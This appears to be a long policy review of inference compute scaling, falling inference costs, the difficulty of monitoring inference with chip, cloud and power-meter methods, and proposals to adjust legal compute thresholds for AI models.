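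Memory might impose another limit. GPT-5.6 Sol can take in 1 million tokens at once, and Ord guesses that gains slow somewhat when a chain of thought exceeds that size and the software has to condense it. AISI's hacking agents kept improving with condensing, so condensing doesn't stop the gains, but it could reduce them.

Even where training compute limits what inference can achieve, the limit for a given amount of training compute rises as algorithms improve. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by two to six times a year. On those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP this year would match one trained with 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP last year, even without extra inference. A fixed legal threshold doesn't adjust for this improvement, so models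 below it may become more capable than legislators considered safe when they chose the figure.

### How fast prices fall

Better methods also make the inference cheaper. Besides distillation, Epoch AI points to new chips, better software for running models, and more concise reasoning. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects historical prices for running benchmarks and finds that the cost of a given score falls five- to tenfold a year, in line with Epoch AI's rough estimate from February 2026. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, and found a much faster fall.

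| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Epoch AI estimate, cited by MIRI | Price per token at equal performance | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of reaching a given capability | Very roughly 5 to 10 times |
| MIRI | Cost of running the Intelligence Index at a given score | Median 73 times |

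The estimates showing the fastest price declines are the least reliable. Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, and Epoch AI says its earlier estimate is poor evidence about reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla's result depends heavily on o1, which was extremely expensive when it came out. The weighted average of his trends is a 32,000-fold fall per year, but only 27-fold if we exclude the score level that o1 distorts. For planning, a five- to tenfold fall per year seems the safer assumption, though it also comes from benchmarks, which overstate the ability of distilled models.

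Developers can't shrink models forever, either. Ruiloba Portilla cites one estimate that the smallest workable model is around 30% of the size Chinchilla's law recommends, and a finding that models below some size never learn rare and complex skills, however much text they train on. Once models can't shrink further, other savings could continue, but one of the main causes of falling prices would be gone.

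### Ord's case that costs are rising

Ord looks at the cost of the best performance available at the time, while Epoch AI looks at the cost of a fixed level of performance. He divides an agent's cost on a task by the hours a person would need to do it. This hourly cost would stay constant if agents did tasks three times as long each year for three times the money. He thinks it has been rising.

His figures come from the METR chart, where a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. Each agent is cheapest per hour at a particular task length, and its hourly cost climbs steeply as tasks approach the agent's limit.

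| Model | Cost per human hour of work | Point on its curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | Cheapest |
| Grok 4 | $13 | Start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 | Tasks of about 45 minutes |
| GPT-5 | $120 | Tasks of 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | Cheapest |
| o3 | $350 | Tasks of 1.5 hours, its limit |

Agents that managed longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest. Ord infers that time horizons measure what is possible before it is practical, and that everyday use will fall further behind. He calls the evidence moderate, which is fair because the chart covers few models, he didn't plot cost against release date, and METR's price estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models may have been several times too high.

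Redwood Research doubts that most progress in 2025 came from spending more on AI relative to what a person would cost for the same work. It makes an exception for results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where developers probably did spend much more. Redwood's figures are made up for illustration, so Ord's evidence on this point is better, though still thin.

### How long a high price delays wide use

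Epoch AI and Ord can both be right. A new capability may arrive at a higher price than the last one did and still become cheap within a few years. The delay before wide use depends on how far the first price exceeds what most users will pay, and on how fast it falls:

delay in years = log(first price / affordable price) / log(yearly fall in price)

| First price compared with the affordable price | Price falls 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 27 times a year |
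|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 24 months | 17 months |
| 1,000 times | 52 months | 36 months | 25 months |

The most expensive case in Ord's table, o3 at its limit, cost only about three times as much as a person. At Epoch AI's rates, its cost would fall below a person's in six to eight months.

If Ord is right, however, the delay gets longer with each new capability. Suppose the price at which new capabilities first appear, relative to what users can afford, triples every year, while the price of any existing capability falls by a factor of five each year. Each tripling adds about eight months to the delay. Capabilities that appear one year apart at the frontier would reach ordinary users about 20 months apart, so wide access would advance at roughly 60% of the frontier's pace.

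Prices may also stop falling for a while if demand outgrows the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts a shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through long records. A shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, although efficiency gains should let the smaller models catch up quickly. Supply is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

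For misuse, the affordable price is the most an attacker will pay for one success. If an attack first costs $50,000, someone willing to spend $1,000 would have to wait 20 to 29 months for the price to fall far enough at Epoch AI's rates. The hacking tasks that AISI ran cost about $10 each, so an attacker would not have to wait for them to become cheaper. An attacker who needs an open-weight model to avoid a company's safeguards has to wait for one to become good enough. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking.

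## 2024 to 2026: Whether inference compute is harder to concentrate and monitor than training compute

An attacker who has found a suitable open-weight model still needs chips to run it, which gives governments another chance to notice. Governments have relied on chips to detect large training runs, because a developer needs thousands of them in one place for weeks or months. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this let regulators follow a few large companies by tracking scarce chips and electricity, without burdening ordinary users. Inference runs on the same chips but is much easier to split up.

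### Linked chips for training

During training, each group of chips takes a share of a batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change to fit it. The groups then combine these changes so that they all start the next step with the same parameters. No group can start that step until the slowest one has finished its calculation.

Model A's training run takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If each chip can do 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% of that, the developer needs about 2,900 chips to finish in 90 days. If each step uses 4 million tokens, the run has 3.75 million steps, or about one every two seconds. Model A has 1 trillion parameters, so at two bytes per correction the chips have to combine about 2 terabytes of corrections at every step. A 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take 27 minutes to carry that. Developers therefore put the chips close together and connect them with specialised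 network equipment.

### Separate copies for inference

A running copy of Model A needs enough memory for all its parameters, which is 1 terabyte at one byte each or half a terabyte at four bits each. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes, so a copy fits on two servers at the higher precision or one at the lower. The chips within a copy exchange data constantly, but copies working on different questions don't need to exchange any. Fifty million tokens of text take up only about 200 megabytes.

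Making 10,000 attempts at a hard problem with Model A, using 50 million tokens for each, would take about 10^23 FLOP. At 10% of peak speed, 390 chips could do this in 30 days. They would hold between 24 and 48 copies of the model, and each copy could be in a different building. The last two rows of the table show the same model serving a very large number of users.

| Use of Model A | FLOP | H100 chips | Chips that need a fast link |
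|---|---|---|---|
| Training in 90 days | 9 × 10^24 | 2,900 | All of them |
| 10,000 long attempts in 30 days | 10^23 | 390 | The 8 or 16 in each copy |
| A billion 500-token replies a day | 10^23 a day | 11,600 | The 8 or 16 in each copy |
| A billion 25,000-token replies a day | 5 × 10^24 a day | 580,000 | The 8 or 16 in each copy |

Ord expects that more companies will be able to supply inference compute than a large training cluster. He concludes that customer identification, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls will do less to limit who can use advanced AI. The second row supports him, because a project of that size needs about an eighth as many chips as Model A's training run and can rent them in small lots.

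Ansari points to services such as Petals and Bittensor, which can divide inference even further by spreading a single request over machines owned by strangers in different places. Each token must then cross the internet several times, so these networks are presumably much slower than a single server. He notes that the largest models have traditionally needed tightly linked clusters even for inference, but that mixture-of-experts designs reduce this need.

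### Large fleets and scattered training

The last two rows of the table, by contrast, suggest that inference at large scale is concentrated. A popular service needs more chips to answer its users than the developer needed to train the model, and the number rises in proportion to the length of the model's reasoning. Few companies own hundreds of thousands of chips, so a government worried about AI replacing workers across an economy or defrauding millions of people at once would still find most of the necessary inference in the data centres of a few large firms. It would have much more trouble finding a project that needs a few hundred chips for a month.

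Training has also become less tied to one site. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model, released in early 2024, across several data centres with very fast connections between them. Researchers have since developed methods that need much less communication, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. If Model A's sites combined results every 500 steps instead of every step, they would send one another a five-hundredth as much data. Each site would still need enough linked chips to train a whole copy. Ansari expects such methods to make training harder to detect by looking for a single large site that uses a lot of power, which may further narrow the difference between training and inference.

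### How laboratories divide their chips

The largest developers do not routinely publish how they split their chips between training and inference. The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, is that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute for research and development, which includes training, and about $2 billion on compute for running models for users. Reasoning models did not yet have many users, so the estimate is a poor guide to the split in 2026.

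Reflection AI, a smaller laboratory, has described its hardware in more detail. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) covers an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 linked chips. By the standard formula, this took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The company then used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model made over 100 million attempts at tasks.

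In that second stage, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated attempts for each chip that updated the model's parameters, so roughly 8,400 to 8,900 of the 10,500 chips were doing inference. A report that divided Reflection's chips into "training" and "inference" would count them all as training, although four in five did work that is technically similar to answering customers' queries.

### Export rules and the H20

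The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, largely to limit the training of leading models there. Caputo counts these controls among the policies that depend on pre-training remaining the main source of progress. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, shows what can happen when regulators measure the wrong property for inference.

The main test in the October 2023 rules multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processed. Sellers needed a licence for chips that scored 4,800 or more. Nvidia kept the H20 well under that figure by cutting its processing speed to about 15% of the H100's, but gave it more and faster memory.

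| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 16-bit numbers | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 148 trillion FLOP/s |
| Score under the rule | 15,800 | 2,400 |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Data read from memory per second | 3.35 terabytes | 4.0 terabytes |

Training depends mostly on processing speed. If both chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, Model A's developer would need about 19,600 H20s instead of 2,900 H100s. Generating text depends more on how fast the chips can read memory, because a model has to fetch its active parameters again for each new token. Model A's active parameters take up 50 gigabytes at four bits each. An eight-chip H20 server can read them about 640 times a second and an eight-chip H100 server about 540 times, so the restricted H20 could generate text for a single user slightly faster than the H100.

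The H20 loses this advantage when a server reads a long document or handles many users at once. The chip can then use each parameter it fetches for many tokens, so processing speed becomes the limit, and the H100 is much faster. An agent that constantly takes in new files and command results does both kinds of work. The rule treated the H20 as a weak chip for all inference, even though it was a good one for some purposes.

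In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or interconnect speed, so the rule now covered the properties that matter for inference. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing speed and faster memory. The government had found a better measure for inference chips within two years but then chose to allow their sale, so the outcome is better evidence about trade policy than about whether such a rule can work.

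Capping the number of chips a country can buy slows it down if it wants to serve its whole population, but hardly affects a single project, even before allowing for smuggling. Caputo describes an American plan from January 2025 that would have capped most countries at 50,000 advanced chips, with exceptions for buyers who met security requirements. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May. A country at the cap could have trained 17 models like Model A at once, or run 128 projects of 10,000 long attempts.

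### What a cloud provider can learn about its customers

Most organisations rent chips, so the company that owns the data centre can give regulators information about who is using them. It knows how many chips each customer rents, for how long, how the chips are connected, and who pays. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that a customer who wants many chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. An order for 2,900 linked chips stands out, but an order for 16 doesn't, because thousands of companies rent that many.

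Customer identification resembles the banking rules that require banks to check who their clients are. Ansari explains that proposals for cloud companies were designed for large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs. Inference arrives as many small requests, often sent by other software, and a reseller or app developer may stand between the provider and the end user. Each provider also sees only its own part of a customer's work.

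Such checks could apply above a certain number of chips, but past thresholds were far too high to cover inference projects. President Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold for computing clusters at a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is equivalent to 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each. The cluster that trained Model A would have reached 3% of that threshold, and the 390-chip project 0.4%. A threshold low enough to cover 390 chips would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

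A provider could also try to work out what kind of job a customer is running without looking at the customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a classifier that achieved 95% accuracy on technical records from over 3,000 AI jobs, and others that did about as well on some computing jobs from power use alone. The first classifier was telling ten model designs apart, not telling training from inference. Its jobs came from a university computing centre, so they were far smaller than a frontier training run. Even with 95% accuracy, a provider checking 10,000 jobs would misjudge 500.

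Erben and colleagues distinguish checking a developer's declared total from finding undeclared training runs. Their suggestions include comparing hardware records with the figure from the parameter formula, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Cloud records help most with a declared run, because the provider knows which customer and months to look at.

### The rhythm of training in a power meter

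Training also leaves a trace outside the computer, in its power use. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange corrections, and they all do this together at every step. Chips that serve customers don't rise and fall together in this way, because requests start and finish continually. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres which found that an operator could safely connect about 21% more equipment than the power supply was nominally built for if the equipment did inference, but only about 3% more if it did training, because all the training peaks came at once.

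*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether an outside inspector could use this rhythm to find undeclared training with a power meter on the cable that feeds the site, without having to trust the operator or its hardware. Earlier methods had reached 97% accuracy using a probe on each chip's power cable, which took 10 million readings a second. A meter for a whole site is much slower and also picks up the power used by everything else in the building.

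The beat also drifts, since one overheated chip or congested cable can slow every step for hours, so a search for one fixed frequency loses track of it. The researchers borrowed a sonar method that follows a tone as it moves, and applied it to five-minute stretches of simulated power readings. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of stretches. It needed only two readings a second. Operators could hide training in some stretches, but doing so was costly, and the method still caught most of those runs within a day.

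With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute stretch, a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such stretches. An inspector therefore has to combine the evidence from many stretches. The researchers did this for their full-day results, where they held false alarms to one run in a thousand. They also warn that the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so another job with a similar cycle would trigger it.

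All of these results come from simulated data, and Kimpson and colleagues chose the strength of the simulated inference load. One job took 90% of the AI power at the simulated site, which is more like a dedicated training centre than a cloud data centre with many customers. The approach could give inspectors a cheap way to look for a large conventional training run. They could not use it to find out how much reasoning a model does for each request, or what the requests are about.

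### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

The meter works for training in which all the chips run in sync, as they usually do in pre-training but often don't in reinforcement learning. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes the standard arrangement for reinforcement learning. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which companies also use to serve customers, generate the model's attempts. Separate training software uses those attempts to update the model's parameters, then sends the new parameters back. Generating the attempts gradually becomes the slowest and most expensive step.

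Developers often use separate machines for generating outputs and for learning from them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster with a small group of servers for training and a larger group for inference. Reflection used a similar division for Beam, in a fully asynchronous system where the generating chips did not wait for the learning chips to finish. From outside, most of such a cluster looks like a busy chatbot service.

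This inference counts towards the European threshold, but an inspector who recognised only the chips used for learning in Reflection's cluster would find 16% to 20% of the hardware involved. Learning and inference run on the same servers with the same software, so a developer could also have legitimate reasons to move chips between them during the day.

Someone with a closer view can find differences between the two uses of inference, which the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) compares.

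| | Serving customers | Generating attempts for training |
|---|---|---|
| When work arrives | At unpredictable times, often in bursts | When the training software launches it |
| Tasks | Generally unrelated requests from different users | Drawn repeatedly from the same collection |
| Main aim | Answer each request promptly | Finish the whole batch quickly |
| Model | Stays the same over many requests | Changes repeatedly as training proceeds |

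Changes to the model's parameters are probably the most useful of these signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers monitoring a chip's memory for repeated parameter changes, and rates this as moderately feasible within about three years. It gives a low rating to the simpler idea of checking the numerical precision a chip uses, because developers now also train at low precision. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts keep receiving new parameters, so a memory check could distinguish them from chips that serve a finished model. But an inspector would need access to the chips or their network, which is much more intrusive than putting a meter on a cable.

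*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more ambitious approach, in which secure hardware would record a chip's work and could prove that the chip had not carried out certain operations. In principle, this could cover inference as well as training. The design is still at an early stage, and it would not apply to the millions of chips that companies have already installed.

### What the provider of a closed model sees

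The difficulties described so far apply to outsiders who monitor chips. A regulator measuring a site's power use, for example, can learn only that the site seems to be training a model. The provider of a closed model is in a much better position, because every request passes through its own systems. It can read the question and the answer, count the tokens, link the request to an account, refuse to continue, and suspend the customer.

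The leading providers already collect most of this information for billing. Ansari finds that they record input and output tokens for each request and can separate out reasoning tokens. A 50-million-token attempt therefore shows up in a provider's records as clearly as 100,000 ordinary replies. The count alone doesn't reveal an attack, since a programmer's agent may use as many tokens on a large piece of software. The provider can tell the difference only by examining what the agent does, and even then a hired security tester may look much like a criminal.

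Providers also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. The limits Ansari lists for Anthropic include 30,000 input tokens a minute for smaller customers and up to 10 million for the largest. If every token in the example counted as input, one attempt would take a smaller customer 28 hours, and 10,000 attempts would take 32 years. The largest customers could finish all 10,000 in 35 days. These limits are a real obstacle to bulk use by unknown customers, but they still allow a single long attempt, which may be all an attacker needs.

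How far back a provider can look depends on how long it keeps its logs. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection records for 30 days by default, though some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Google's standard period is 90 days, but for certain powerful models with both civilian and military or criminal uses, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Google keeps requests and answers for 60 days. This rule applies on Google's cloud regardless of what Anthropic does elsewhere, so both companies may be monitoring the same request. An investigator who learns of an attack four months later may find no remaining records.

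Identity checks have gaps too. Ansari calls what providers do "authenticated account identity", which falls short of banks' full checks. A provider may know that an account has a working payment card without knowing who is using the account.

### Privacy and national borders

With more thorough monitoring, companies or governments would read more of what people ask. Unlike records of training runs, which describe a company's business, records of requests may contain a patient's symptoms, a lawyer's drafts or a journalist's sources. Ansari compares government monitoring of requests to the surveillance of communications, and says it remains unclear whether privacy law in the EU, the United States and elsewhere would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful.

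Token counts are less sensitive than text, and a provider could report only the accounts that use unusually many tokens. This would protect most people's privacy, but the provider would again have to tell attackers from programmers. Secure hardware might eventually let a provider prove which model it ran without revealing the conversation. Google and Amazon sell the basic technology for other kinds of computing, but no major provider offered it for language model requests when Ansari collected his evidence in May 2026.

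A single request can also involve a user, provider, data centre and chip maker in four different countries, whose rules may differ. Yet inference gives some governments more influence than training does. Most governments have no large training clusters in their countries, and the models they worry about come from abroad. They can still set conditions for services offered to their residents, and for many of them this is the only part of the process they can regulate.

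### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

*Beyond Training*, Ansari's September 2026 review, covers six ways to monitor inference, seven to verify what a system has done and seven to enforce limits. He rates each by how close it is to practical use.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis already in commercial use | 15 | Token counts, account identity, rate limits, filters on answers, suspension of customers |
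| About 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Logs of which blocks of a mixture-of-experts model each request uses; inference in secure hardware that can prove which model ran |
| About 5 to 10 years away | 2 | Mathematical proofs that a stated model produced an answer; hardware certificates for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the power that each request uses |

It is encouraging that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms get the top rating, but the rating only requires that at least one major provider sells or uses the underlying technology. A mechanism can qualify without being secure against cheating or open to inspection by a regulator. One of the fifteen is capability test reporting, in which providers describe their tests in their own words and outsiders can't confirm the results from the report alone. Another tracks where a request goes, but it records the region the provider assigned, not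 the physical location of the chip.

Ansari rated the mechanisms himself, using documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with him on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. A common measure of agreement gave 0.74, which counts as substantial, but a version that treats all disagreements alike gave 0.53. Both figures are weak evidence because they are based on only seven cases.

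Ansari also rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a user with few resources, but none as adequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards built into it. The mechanisms therefore work best on the ordinary customers of companies that want to cooperate.

He adds that any method that looks for large amounts of inference will become less reliable as models improve. For example, a provider might examine every task above 50 million tokens. If next year's model needs only 10 million for the same attack, the rule would miss it, much as a fixed training-compute threshold misses models trained with better methods.

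### Open-weight models on private hardware

A provider cannot monitor or limit how someone uses a model that they download and run on their own machines. There is no account, log or token limit, and nobody else sees the requests. Ansari accepts that his mechanisms lose most of their effectiveness in this case, and points back to controls on the chips themselves. If the user rents the chips, a cloud company still knows who is paying and could notice unusual use, but it normally has no reason to read the model's output.

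Someone who owns the hardware leaves even less of a trail. The 390 chips in the earlier example amount to 49 eight-chip servers, which a university or a medium-sized company might buy for ordinary research. A register of chip sales could show where the chips went, but not how they were used. Someone who needed only a few dozen attempts could run them on one or two servers.

The number of chips needed also falls as inference gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given result falls five- to tenfold a year. If the hardware needed fell as fast, the project that takes 390 chips today would take between 4 and 16 in two years. Governments could still find the largest training clusters and the data centres that serve millions of people, but they would have no practical way to single out one buyer of two servers from the many others.

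## 2025 and 2026: Proposals for rules that take inference into account

A government can change the rules for a model's developer even if it can't see who is running the model. Researchers have suggested counting inference compute along with training compute, moving the training threshold, regulating companies instead of models, and testing models at stated token budgets.

Model A can be used to test all of these. Its training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. If its users let it write 50,000 tokens per answer, 100 times the usual 500, each answer costs about five cents at the rental price used earlier. The exchange rate between inference and training determines how much training this is equivalent to.

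| Orders of magnitude of inference that replace one of training | Where the rate comes from | Model A counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low end of the 2023 range | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1.16 | MIRI's data, with the arithmetic corrected | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 1.4 | MIRI's published figure | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | High end of the 2023 range | 9 × 10^25 |

Model A's training compute hasn't changed, but at every rate it performs like a model trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, at least on tasks where inference can replace that much training.

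### Counting inference as if it were training

Pistillo and Villalobos make the most direct proposal, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They would treat a model as over the threshold if its above-normal inference is equivalent to enough extra training compute to put it there. A regulator would work out how many orders of magnitude above normal the inference is, convert them into orders of magnitude of training compute, and raise the training total by that many. Adding the inference FLOP directly to the training total would barely change it.

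In their worked example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP for inference, and its developer raises this to 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four. A figure of 10^14 would fit the rest of the example, which treats three orders of magnitude of inference compute as equal to about two of training compute and so counts the model as 10^26 FLOP. That total may still be right with 10^15, because they also say that gains usually level off after two or three orders of magnitude, except in mathematics and coding.

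The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. The proposal defines inference compute as compute per request, but its baseline of 10^11 FLOP is roughly what a model of that size uses on a single token. By that measure, Model A's ordinary 500-token reply is 500 times normal, and almost any chatbot would get a large upward adjustment. A workable rule would have to define a normal answer, probably separately for agents. If an agent's normal run takes 500,000 tokens, 100 times normal is 50 million tokens, compared with 50,000 for a chatbot that normally replies in 500.

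Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that developers may not want to avoid a threshold by replacing training with inference, because heavy inference makes every request more expensive, though the expense matters much less to someone with only a few important tasks. They also see a problem with enforcement. They estimate that inference can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute in mathematics and coding, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would require regulators to monitor models trained with as little as 10^22 FLOP. Hundreds of models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote.

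Ord objects to the approach itself. Existing thresholds try to separate systems that could be dangerous from systems that can't, so they regulate dangerous objects. A threshold that includes inference in deployment regulates dangerous uses instead, because the same copy of Model A is below it at 500 tokens and above it at 50,000. If somebody else is running the model, the developer may not know whether it is above the threshold. A partial answer is to count the most inference the developer offers to any customer, regardless of how much each customer uses. That would make the total a property of the product again, but it wouldn't work for a model that people can download.

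Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a more general formula, which they call straightforward but imperfect:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The proposal doesn't include values for the weights a and b. Setting a to 1 and b to 0.7 gives the same exchange rate as Ord's rule of thumb. With logarithms to base 10, Model A scores 34.75 when it uses 10^14 FLOP on an ordinary reply and 36.15 when it uses 100 times as much. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, using 10^14 on a reply, scores 34.8. If lawmakers set the new threshold at 34.8, Model A would be just below it on an ordinary reply and well above it when using 100 times as much compute.

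Under the formula, a model's score keeps rising with extra inference whether or not the extra tokens improve the results. With these weights, a tiny model trained with 10^20 FLOP would cross the threshold by using 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP on one task, which is 14 times its training compute. Nobody has shown that such a model becomes dangerous. One could cap the inference term, but the cap would have to differ between tasks, since repeated attempts help far more with programs that a computer can check than with medical advice.

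Epoch AI points out that researchers know little about how much each use of compute adds to capability, and less about how the uses interact. The value of reasoning training, for instance, may depend on the strength of the pre-trained model and on the quality of the reward model that scores its attempts. Legislators who wrote any formula of this kind into law now would mostly be guessing at the weights.

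### Moving the training threshold

If including inference in the total is too difficult, a regulator can instead allow for it in advance. Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for all models and adding a lower one, for example 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. At MIRI's published exchange rate, the 100-fold difference between those thresholds is equivalent to using about 630 times the normal amount of inference. The lower threshold would cover both Model A and DeepSeek-R1 as soon as they had been trained to reason at length.

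Ord acknowledges that this would make the rules more complicated and leave fewer clear cutoffs. The main difficulty is deciding which models have had the relevant post-training. The amount of compute used doesn't settle this, since Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning models show that even a tiny round of reinforcement learning can matter. A regulator could check whether a model's scores keep rising when it gets ten times more tokens, but that is already a capability test. A developer could also release a model without the reasoning training and leave others to add it, which takes little compute.

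The lower threshold would also cover many more models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Both numbers must be higher now. Leading developers have also adopted reasoning training, so the exception for models without it would apply to fewer and fewer models.

By contrast, Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Joint Research Centre, would leave out downstream inference and raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it picks out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They allow that a measure combining downstream inference with training compute could be useful in other contexts.

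A threshold that tracks the frontier needs frequent adjustment. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for roughly a doubling. The study suggests that regulators publish the range they expect in advance, because a training run takes two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply when it ends. Linking the threshold automatically to the largest known run would save work, but it would also give the leading laboratories a reason to time their disclosures to shift the threshold. The number of covered models is also hard to forecast. The study's estimates of how many would pass 10^25 FLOP, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007.

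Model A would be outside this system at any token budget, unless the Commission designated it individually. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators lower the threshold to follow spreading capabilities only as a last resort. They also say compute thresholds would fail altogether if developers kept the same base model and improved it with post-training that took little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. That seems too confident given how little compute DeepSeek had needed to turn its base model into R1, although developers also continued to build larger base models.

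MIRI's draft international agreement, which aims to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has much lower limits and treats post-training separately.

| Compute | What the draft agreement would do |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP | Require declaration, approval and oversight |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit it |

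The post-training limit matters here because reasoning training makes long inference useful but adds too little compute to noticeably change a model's total. By Epoch AI's estimate, R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit. But a developer can also teach a model to reason by training it to imitate examples from a stronger model, as Microsoft did before its small round of reinforcement learning. The limit would therefore block a repeat of R1's training but would not stop developers from copying R1's reasoning this way, and anyone can use R1 to generate the examples because its parameters are published.

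This agreement would prohibit Model A, whose training took nine times the maximum. It would permit a model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP, which at 100 times normal inference would count as a model trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP by MIRI's published rate. Ruiloba Portilla, in a study for MIRI, accepts that thresholds should take such jumps into account but leaves the size of the allowance to future work. To keep any model at 100 times normal inference from outperforming a 10^24 FLOP model at normal inference, negotiators would have to prohibit training above about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

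These limits would cover many harmless models, including most of the commercial models people use every day. That is part of MIRI's purpose, because the agreement is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence and would fail if most developers could carry on. The limits look harder to defend on enforcement, because inspectors would have to find clusters small enough that a university department might own them, and tell post-training from ordinary inference on them. At the chip speed assumed for Model A's training, about ten H100s could carry out 10^22 FLOP in a month, and about a hundred could carry out 10^23.

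### Regulating companies by spending or revenue

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that develop advanced AI, rather than individual models, once their spending or revenue passes a limit. A company's duties could then cover all of its work, including experiments, training, synthetic data, internal use and inference for customers, so nobody would have to decide which FLOP belong to which model. Epoch AI lists regulating organisations among its options for this reason, along with rules for the applications that pose the greatest risks. The revenue tests in American state laws move only partly towards this approach, because they still apply alongside a training threshold.

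This approach deals well with changes that a single training compute figure doesn't capture. A large company that gives its customers 100 times more inference is already under supervision, so a regulator can ask how this changes the risks. The regulator can also ask about a model that the company keeps in-house and runs at length to produce training data for its successor.

Any limit high enough to spare ordinary start-ups could also miss a small developer that spends only a few million dollars on a training run. At the price that Heim and Koessler assumed, Model A's training run cost about $6.3 million. DeepSeek gave a similar figure for R1 and its base model, although that excludes experiments and salaries. The largest companies usually reach new capabilities first, so supervising them is a good way to learn about new dangers early, but it does little about a dangerous model that a smaller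 company builds a year later.

Erben and colleagues consider a related trigger, the cost of training one model. They think it is feasible but see little advantage over counting FLOP. Regulators would have to adjust it as computation gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.35 a year, and decide whether salaries and failed experiments count. A company-wide spending total avoids having to assign each expense to a model, but accountants would still have to decide what counts as AI spending at a firm that also runs a search engine or builds cars.

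### Declared budgets and tests

Caparelli Piochi wants the amount of inference to become something regulators can govern directly. He proposes three reforms, each of which could go into a technical annex to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

- The provider declares the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model. Signed technical specifications and audit-quality logs would support the declaration.
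- Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available in deployment.
- For high-risk applications, the provider keeps the model's full reasoning and gives auditors access on request.

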